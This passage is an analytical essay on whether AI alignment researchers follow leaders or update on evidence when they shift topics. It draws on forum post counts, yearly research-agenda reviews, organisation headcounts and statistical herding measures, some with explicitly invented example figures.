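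Ngo says that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He also found that he had once downvoted a post in an early debate about challenging AI companies, probably because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. Few people admit to such motives, so his account is good evidence that they affected at least one researcher. His claims about other people's motives are less reliable. He wrote, for example, that Amodei was unwilling to hold back a paper on how models improve with scale, but retracted this when he saw further evidence.

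Ngo softened another claim after a reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had praised an early paper on training models with human feedback. Yudkowsky said he liked it because its authors foresaw that the method would break down under too much pressure, and measured how far it could go. Ngo replied that this moved him a little towards thinking the work had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight. Yudkowsky was one of the field's harshest critics, so loyalty to OpenAI probably doesn't explain his praise.

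Marks said he would have made the same choices as Christiano and should change course if those choices had made things worse, but that Ngo had not shown that they did. He argued that current models could easily have been more dangerous, for instance if they didn't write out reasoning that people can monitor. Ngo answered that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. He would like people to treat arguments that depend on such guesses as rationalisation by default, unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity. Another commenter objected that this would demand too much conformity and rule out too many good plans. Ngo's rule would also be a poor test for herding, because honest researchers with sound but speculative arguments would fail it too.

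Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, accepted much of Ngo's description but doubted the remedy. Early in 2023 his group had several ideas for making language models more capable, but it decided not to publish them and worked on other things. It got almost no credit for this, and for some time it struggled to keep staff and raise money. Kulveit thinks that most people in such a position change their beliefs until the rewarded choice seems right to them, rather than knowingly trading safety for money. If so, a researcher can sincerely give her reasons and still be wrong about what influenced her.

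Rationalising differs from herding because people can rationalise a choice that nobody else has made. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a response to Ngo's series, quotes a passage in which he comes closer to alleging herding. He says that the community gave up clarity about AGI to conform to the outlook of machine learning. Testing that claim would require finding out which researchers adopted the outlook because their colleagues held it, and which adopted it because the systems built on it kept getting better.

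### How much stated reasons are worth

Reasons that people publish after a move are weak evidence, because nearly everyone can produce some. Suppose, using invented figures, that plausible reasons are published afterwards by 80% of researchers who update and 60% of those who herd. The likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 60, or about 1.3, so an observer who was 50% confident that a researcher had updated would become 57% confident after seeing such reasons. Christiano's later defence of his work on human feedback is weak evidence for the same reason. According to Ngo, the original version didn't mention ChatGPT, which was the most obvious objection to it.

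The reasons people give for moving are much stronger evidence of updating when they said beforehand what would change their minds. Suppose that 30% of updaters name such an event, see it happen and then move, but only 5% of herders do. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the same observer, starting from even odds, becomes 86% confident that a person who does this is an updater. Such statements are rare. DeepMind's team, for example, announced its standard for sparse autoencoders only when it reported that the autoencoders had failed to meet it.

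Christiano's 2016 argument comes fairly close to this ideal. He wrote it years before ChatGPT, gave a rough probability, and described how strong evidence that alignment was infeasible should change researchers' priorities. Soares's optimism in 2018 was also a kind of prediction, and he admitted that it had failed. But he hadn't said how much progress he expected or by when, so nobody outside MIRI could have told that it was failing. In a discussion of the 2024 strategy, someone replying on MIRI's side wrote that they would be much less keen on government intervention if they didn't think alignment research would be too slow. The position can therefore be challenged, although it is unclear what would count as fast enough.

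Ngo wants individuals to state such conditions in their own names, because no one person is accountable for a group statement. But a statement signed by one person can still be a group effort. Several MIRI staff helped write the 2018 post that appeared under Soares's name.

Silence is informative only if the person was free to speak. If 20% of updaters and 40% of herders would normally say nothing, silence halves the odds that a person updated rather than herded. At an organisation that keeps nearly all its research private, both groups will usually be silent at similar rates, so the observer learns almost nothing.

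A reader's comment on Ngo's essay suggests something that could help with this. People who hold back dangerous ideas could write them down and publish a hash of the text, which is a short code that doesn't reveal what the text says. When the ideas are no longer secret, they can release the text, and anyone can check that it matches the hash. Another reader thought that writing up technical ideas well enough would take too much effort, but a condition for giving up a project may need only a paragraph. If MIRI had published a hash of such a paragraph in 2018 and released the text in 2020, outsiders could have checked whether it was following its own rule without learning anything about the research.

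## What forum tags, paper counts and hiring show about alignment topics

Counts of posts, papers and jobs can help check for herding because they include researchers who leave a topic without explaining why. But the counts don't show people's reasons for moving, so the reflection problem remains. Alignment research adds a more basic difficulty, because a topic can seem to grow or shrink when only the counting method has changed.

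### Sorting posts and papers by their wording

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) used software to sort the field into topics. They collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated site where researchers share ideas, and 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv. A language model turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts on similar subjects. A standard algorithm then grouped the texts into five clusters, which the researchers named partly by looking at who had written most in each.

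| Cluster | Articles | Credited to its five most prolific authors |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations (mostly theory, including agent foundations) | 988 | 444 |
| Value alignment | 670 | 165 |
| Tool alignment (language models and similar systems) | 593 | 75 |
| Agent alignment (systems that act and learn from rewards) | 567 | 163 |
| AI governance | 383 | 70 |

The last column counts an article twice if two of the five wrote it together, but the contrast is still large. Five people account for up to 45% of the articles in alignment foundations, where the field began, and up to 13% in tool alignment. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, both then at MIRI, have 189 articles between them in the foundations cluster. If those two had stopped posting, the topic could have lost nearly a fifth of its output without anyone else changing their mind, so an observer should also count how many people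 are writing.

The study also includes an example of a false trend. When Kirchner and colleagues plotted their articles by year, the number of arXiv papers fell sharply after 2019 while the number of forum posts kept rising. They suspected they had missed recent papers, because they had built the arXiv part of the dataset by extending an older collection by hand. So they trained a classifier to recognise alignment papers and ran it on arXiv's AI section. After they added the papers it found, the arXiv count rose as fast as the forum count.

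This error would also have distorted the apparent mix of topics. Theoretical work mostly appears on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv, so the missing papers would have made the field seem to turn towards theory. The repaired count may also be biased, because the classifier was trained on papers that people already regarded as alignment research and is probably better at finding papers on familiar topics than on new ones.

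Kirchner and colleagues warn that their choice of five clusters was partly subjective, and that two articles can use similar words without sharing a method or an agenda. Their data also end in 2022, before sparse autoencoders became popular.

Counts from a single site get less reliable as a field matures. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) reported that parts of AI safety had become mainstream, which made it hard to find everyone who didn't post on the forums, so it also searched conferences and arXiv. A successful topic may move from forum posts to conference papers, and a count of posts alone would then show a decline.

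### The jump in AI posts on LessWrong

Every Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong, a larger forum about reasoning and AI, so adding the two sites' post counts together counts the same work twice. *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), by the LessWrong team, reports the number of posts with each of six core tags, such as AI, Rationality and World Modeling. In 2021 no core tag covered more than 30% of posts. The number of AI posts rose sharply from April 2022, while the numbers for most other tags stayed about the same.

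Post counts on other topics held steady, which suggests that the AI posts were mainly additions and that few regular writers had abandoned other subjects. Shares would be misleading here, because a topic's share can fall while its count stays the same. Suppose a forum has 100 posts a month, 30 of them on AI and 20 on rationality. If AI posts rise to 100 and nothing else changes, rationality's share falls from 20% to 12%, even though there are still 20 posts on it.

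The team suggested several causes. Eliezer Yudkowsky published two very pessimistic essays about AI that spring, and many readers took the danger seriously for the first time. The AI models PaLM and DALL-E 2 came out at about the same time. Recruitment programmes such as SERI MATS (now MATS) and Refine had also begun to bring in full-time researchers. In the terms used for herding, Yudkowsky was a leader, the models were a common shock, and the programmes changed who was in the field. All of this happened within a few months, so monthly totals can't separate the causes. Reading a sample of the new posts could help, noting what each one responds to and whether its author was new to the site or had come through one of the programmes.

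Even then, the AI tag is too broad to show shifts between alignment topics. A researcher who switched from agent foundations to experiments on language models would have used the same tag for both.

People also often apply finer tags late. A tag for a method tends to appear once the method is popular, and someone then has to label the older posts. Suppose a forum has ten posts a month on a method all year. In June a user creates a tag for it and labels every later post, but only three in ten of the earlier ones. The tag count jumps from three a month to ten, although interest in the method hasn't changed. One LessWrong reader who had hidden the AI tag complained that untagged posts about AI still got through, so the labelling was incomplete even for a core tag. Classifying all the posts afresh by one rule is safer than relying on the tags.

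The people who run a forum also affect what its users write about. LessWrong's team worried that so many AI posts would drive away people with other interests. It rewrote the site's introductory material and planned to change the default filters, and by January 2023 it was promoting posts on rationality and world modelling. Later counts may partly reflect these decisions.

Citations on the forum are also hard to use. Another reader pointed out that most LessWrong posts don't cite related work, so it's unclear whether an author is adding to an old idea, explaining it better or reinventing it. This is a serious problem for detecting herding, because reinventing an idea provides some independent support for it, but repeating it without a citation does not.

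### Three yearly lists of research agendas

The yearly *Shallow review* comes closer to tracking agendas. Since 2023 it has listed active lines of technical safety research, with some of the researchers involved, recent outputs and often a guess at the number of full-time staff. Its compilers deliberately work quickly, spending about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two in 2025.

The lists have grown much faster than the field. The first had about 200 links, the second about 300 and the third about 800. According to *Methodology*, which explains how the compilers made the 2025 edition, "We looked harder and the field has grown." They estimate that the field grows about 20% a year, so most of the increase between 2024 and 2025 came from looking harder. An agenda with ten links in 2024 would have needed about 27 in 2025 to keep the same share of the list.

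For sparse autoencoders, the 2024 entry lists 17 outputs, and the equivalent 2025 entry, "sparse coding", lists 44 in the copy published by Arb Research, which ran the project. Two other agendas useful for comparison are AI control and activation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity to steer its behaviour.

| Agenda | Outputs, 2024 | Outputs, 2025 | Share of all links, 2024 | Share of all links, 2025 |
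|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | 17 | 44 | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| Control | 5 | 22 | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Activation engineering | 12 | 15 | 4.0% | 1.9% |

The shares are approximate because the totals are round numbers and the compilers redrew some boundaries between editions. Still, the raw count for sparse autoencoders rose by 159% while their share hardly changed.

The 2025 edition covers the year to 30 November 2025, including about eight months after DeepMind's team announced that it was giving the method lower priority. Although the title of one critique on the list says "the Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped", the counts show no sign that researchers left the method in large numbers during that period. That would fit the slow response to failed replications in psychology, but it would also fit ordinary publishing delays, since work on many of the 2025 papers must have begun before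 March.

A topic's paper count includes papers that argue against the method. At least four of the 44 outputs have titles that mention a weakness in the method, including the study by Kantamneni and colleagues that found sparse autoencoders of little use for classification. A negative result can therefore raise the count for a while, because people publish criticisms of the method and replies to them. Measuring support would require reading the papers and separating those that use the method from those that test it.

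The names changed more than the counts did. The 2024 entry named ten people, including Neel Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Senthooran Rajamanoharan of DeepMind. Only one of the ten, Leo Gao of OpenAI, is among the nine named under sparse coding in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). Six of the others appear there under neighbouring topics, such as detecting lies and reverse-engineering models. Perhaps some of the best-informed specialists moved on and newer researchers replaced them, which a stable total would hide. But the compilers call these lists "some names", and Nanda is an author of at least two of the 44 outputs, so the turnover could partly reflect whom they happened to pick.

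The staff estimates are too vague to show whether staffing grew. The guess for sparse autoencoders went from 10–50 full-time staff in 2024 to 50–100 in 2025, which is compatible with anything from no change (50 in both years) to a tenfold increase (from 10 to 100).

### Agendas that vanish and return under new names

In 2023 the compilers had an entry for Anthropic's work on "externalised reasoning oversight", which aimed to make a model write out its reasoning so that people could check it for signs of danger. In 2024 they moved the entry to a list of agendas without public outputs. In 2025 they had a section on "chain of thought monitoring", the checking of a model's written reasoning, with 17 outputs. An old idea had probably become practical because models that reason at length in writing had arrived in September 2024, though the headings alone make it look as if one agenda ended and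 another began. If so, the growth was a response to a common shock.

The apparent revival of agent foundations between the 2024 and 2025 editions reflects a change in what was listed, from one team's work to a whole subject. The 2024 edition put MIRI's programme in its "graveyard" of inactive work, with a note that some of its members continued elsewhere. The 2025 edition has an entry for agent foundations with ten outputs, and lists Demski among its researchers. At least four of the ten outputs share one author, Cole Wyeth, so the topic's count still depends heavily on a few people.

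New names can also hide continuity in the largest category. The compilers renamed "prosaic alignment" to "iterative alignment" in 2024 because they wanted a name that the people doing the work would accept. They estimated its staff at roughly 1,000 in 2023, more than 1,000 in 2024 and more than 500 in 2025. The 2025 figure is compatible with the earlier ones because it is only a lower bound, and the compilers qualify it with the words "in some sense". It therefore doesn't show that the AI industry halved its main alignment effort in a year.

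The definition of "pragmatic interpretability" matters even more, because DeepMind's team uses the name for its new direction. The 2025 edition lists only three outputs under that topic, but it has separate entries for activation engineering, monitoring concepts, detecting lies, extracting hidden knowledge and comparing models before and after fine-tuning. DeepMind's team would probably regard much of that work as pragmatic. Including all of it raises the total from three to 58, which is more than the total for sparse coding, though a few items appear under more than one heading.

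How the compilers choose and group entries affects how much the field seems to follow leaders. In 2024 they collected every Alignment Forum post and then reviewed the top 100 by votes and novelty, which favours work that the community already liked. In 2025 they gathered all papers by about 120 known safety researchers, along with papers that used certain terms. They also made the agendas "less charisma-based and more about solution type". Headings such as "Redwood: control evaluations" make researchers seem to gather around organisations and people. Listing the same work by method removes that impression, although the researchers are no more independent than before.

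The compilers acknowledge many of these problems. They say they mostly capture work on problems clear enough to write a paper about, which probably puts agent foundations at a disadvantage. They also warn that leaving out a paper or researcher is not strong evidence of irrelevance. Some errors are easy to find. The entry on testing models' capabilities lists 34 outputs, but two appear twice, and another is a funder's announcement of a new grant programme.

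A sudden rise in output on a topic does not by itself distinguish updating from herding. "Emergent misalignment", the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as a single antisocial task, can make it misbehave much more widely, was a new agenda in 2025 and already had 17 outputs. The work followed a striking result, as we would expect if researchers were updating on evidence, but a fashion could start the same way. Telling them apart requires checking whether later researchers repeated the experiment on other models and tried to explain it, or just adopted the term.

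### What headcounts say about topics

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates the number of people at each safety organisation. It lists 70 technical organisations with 645 full-time equivalents (two half-time researchers count as one), and their total staff has grown by about 21% a year. At that rate, a topic whose staff stays constant loses 17% of its share of the field each year and 44% in three years, even if nobody leaves it.

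Each organisation has one topic label, so the figures can be added up by topic. The ten organisations labelled interpretability have about 122 people, and the three labelled testing models have 100. Those labelled agent foundations have 18, of whom ten were at MIRI, which the list marks as closed in 2024.

A few employers dominate these totals. Anthropic and the start-up Goodfire account for 69 of the 122 people in interpretability, or 57%. Half of the people who test models work at the UK AI Security Institute, so one government's budget decision could change that topic's numbers.

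Giving each organization a single label hides most of the information needed to detect herding. All 40 people attributed to Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, although the company has other safety teams. All 30 at Google DeepMind count as "miscellaneous", including its interpretability team. That team's decision to give up full reverse-engineering would not have changed the dataset, but relabelling Anthropic would cut the interpretability total by a third even if nobody's work had changed.

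The organisations' founding dates are somewhat more informative. Six of the 15 organisations founded in 2024, when enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders was high, work on interpretability, compared with none of the five founded in 2025. This could be an early response to the negative results, but it could easily be chance. If the founding year made no difference, there would be about a 13% chance that none of the six interpretability organisations was among the five newest. The list was also made in September 2025, and its compiler says it omits organisations founded later that year.

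Other estimates differ widely. The growth analysis lists 15 safety researchers at OpenAI, while the 2024 *Shallow review* reports a figure of 80 for OpenAI's Safety Systems team, many of whom worked on tasks such as blocking offensive words. The growth analysis also lists 15 people in David Krueger's group at Cambridge, which the 2024 *Shallow review* had already placed in its "graveyard" while listing a smaller Krueger group at Mila in Montreal. One commenter, who works on technical safety in academia, argued that the analysis measures employment at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and its author largely agreed. If people in ordinary university departments respond differently to negative results, the analysis won't show it.

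Labels that people choose for themselves can grow faster than staff numbers. By one count, 45 researchers had an "AI governance" label on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 had one in 2025, nearly seven times as many. Over the same period, the estimated number of staff working on non-technical AI safety grew about fivefold, from 100 to 500. Some of the researchers may have changed their work, and others may have adopted a more current name for what they were already doing.

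### Why hiring follows belief slowly

Job figures are poor evidence of when people changed their minds about a topic, but better evidence of when an organisation committed money to the change. A laboratory that loses faith in a method in March may already have offered jobs to people who will start work on that method in the summer. Filling a post on the replacement topic requires a budget, then an advertisement and interviews, and the new researcher's first paper may appear a year after that. Headcounts fall even more slowly, because an employer can move existing staff to a new topic without hiring or dismissing anyone.

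Alignment funding often comes from a few sources. For 2023 and 2024, the 2024 *Shallow review* recorded about $6.4 million in publicly announced funding for control, an entry that mainly covers Redwood Research, and $123,000 for Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of agents. A topic with 52 times the money will attract more staff even if the evidence for both is equally good. The compilers stopped collecting these figures in 2025, so readers can't use them to tell whether money moved before or after researchers did.

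Open Philanthropy, a large foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered $40 million across 21 areas of technical safety research in a single call for proposals. A call like this is a common shock, and its effects would look like herding on a chart of new projects. It can also change how researchers describe their work, since applicants have good reason to use the funder's terms. An observer should plot the opening and closing dates of such calls on the same timeline as the negative results.

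Career advice can have a similar effect on newcomers. The 2024 *Shallow review* notes that 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with social impact, made AI governance research its top recommendation after four years of ranking technical safety first. If more graduates then applied for governance jobs, many would have been following one adviser's judgement, even if that adviser had studied the evidence carefully.

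Companies have their own interests in what their researchers study. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviews safety research at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and analyses the companies' incentives. It makes sense to examine both, because three employers of this size can change a field's hiring even if most of its researchers' beliefs stay the same.

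None of these sources gives yearly counts of vacancies or fellowship places for a single agenda. Figures from a programme such as MATS would be useful if they showed applications and places separately for each topic, because a fall in applications would reflect newcomers' choices and a fall in places would mainly reflect mentors' choices.

### Measuring whether groups move together

With better data, an observer could use a measure that the economists Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny introduced in 1992 to study fund managers. It measures how much more managers trade the same stock in the same direction than they would by chance. For research groups, expanding or cutting work on an agenda can stand in for buying or selling a stock.

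Suppose 20 groups change how much they work on an agenda in one year, and 14 of them cut back. If half of all such changes across the field that year were cuts, the expected share of cuts is 0.50. The actual share is 14 ÷ 20 = 0.70, which is 0.20 higher.

Some of that excess could be luck. If each group tossed a fair coin, the number of cuts would rarely be exactly ten. It would differ from ten by 1.76 on average, in one direction or the other, which is 0.088 as a share of 20 groups. The measure subtracts this:

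|14/20 − 0.50| − 0.088 = 0.20 − 0.088 ≈ 0.11.

A positive number means the groups moved together more than independent coin-tossers usually do. One such result is weak evidence, because 20 coin tosses split 14 to 6 or more unevenly about 12% of the time, so economists average the measure over many shares and periods.

Even a reliable 0.11 would not show that anyone copied. Suppose 14 of the 20 groups cut the agenda, and ten of them would have done so anyway. The other four might have cut it because a famous laboratory did, because they read a negative result and reproduced it on their own models, or because they all lost grants from the same funder. The measure is 0.11 in all three cases.

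The measure also depends heavily on the expected share. In a growing field, most changes may be expansions and only 30% cuts. The same 14 groups then exceed the expected share by 0.40. Subtracting about 0.08 for chance leaves a measure of 0.32, nearly triple the earlier value. The measure can also miss herding. If a leader cuts an agenda in December and its followers cut it over the next two years, each year's figure may look unremarkable.

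The measure is more useful when the observer divides the groups by their ties to the leader. Suppose that ten of the 20 groups share staff, authors or funders with the leader and ten do not. If nine of the tied groups and five of the others cut the agenda, the total is still 14. With only ten groups on each side, the allowance for chance is about 0.12, so the measure is 0.28 for the tied groups and −0.12 for the others. If seven groups on each side cut the agenda, both figures are 0.08. Cuts concentrated among the tied groups fit copying much better than evenly spread cuts do, although a shared funder could also produce that pattern. The sample is still small, and even if ties made no difference, at least nine of the 14 cuts would fall among the tied groups about 7% of the time.

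### A before-and-after test

A stronger test compares the agenda with similar ones before and after a dated negative result, much as the studies of retractions and scientists' deaths did. The observer should also record when the leader announced its move. If the agenda shrinks after the result but before the announcement, followers can't have been responding to the announcement, though they may have heard about the move privately.

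Each agenda's share of new projects is the best measure, because finished papers appear late and the growth of the field doesn't inflate a share. Topic definitions have to stay the same for every year, even if the names changed. It also helps to choose the comparison agendas before looking at the outcome. They should have been similar to the affected agenda in size, age and growth until the negative result.

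In this invented example, the last column gives the change in the agenda's share minus the change in similar agendas' average share.

| Groups | The agenda, before and after | Similar agendas, before and after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ties to the leader | 20% → 9% | 10% → 9% | −10 points |
| Without ties | 12% → 8% | 10% → 9% | −3 points |

The groups without ties to the leader cut the agenda by three points more than they cut similar work. They had less reason to follow the leader, so this is the best evidence that the result itself mattered. The tied groups cut it by a further seven points. They may have copied the leader, or they may have lost shared staff and money or seen its unpublished data. If the groups without ties had only gone from 12% to 11%, they would have cut the agenda no more than similar work, and the whole extra cut would have come from the tied groups.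 That would be much more worrying, especially if the tied groups gave no reasons of their own.

The comparison agendas must not be ones that leavers are likely to join, because each move would then be counted twice. Suppose sparse autoencoders and linear probes each have 50 projects, and ten researchers with one project each switch from the first to the second. The totals become 40 and 60. Subtracting the change in probes (+10) from the change in sparse autoencoders (−10) gives −20, twice the number who left. Control or the study of training data might be a better comparison than probes, even though those topics are less similar to sparse autoencoders.

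The observer can repeat the comparison with a false date, as though the negative result had appeared a year earlier. If the drop is similar, the agenda was probably declining already. The comparison should also cover several years after the real date, since the response to failed replications in psychology took time to grow.

DeepMind's announcement about sparse autoencoders came soon after two of the negative results it cited, and a yearly list can't separate events a few weeks apart. The test would need the month each project began, from sources such as grant applications or the first commits in public code repositories. The *Shallow review* team has published its code and data for 2025, including about 3,300 candidate links. Someone could sort those links using one fixed set of definitions, extend the collection to earlier and later years, and mark which authors had worked with DeepMind.
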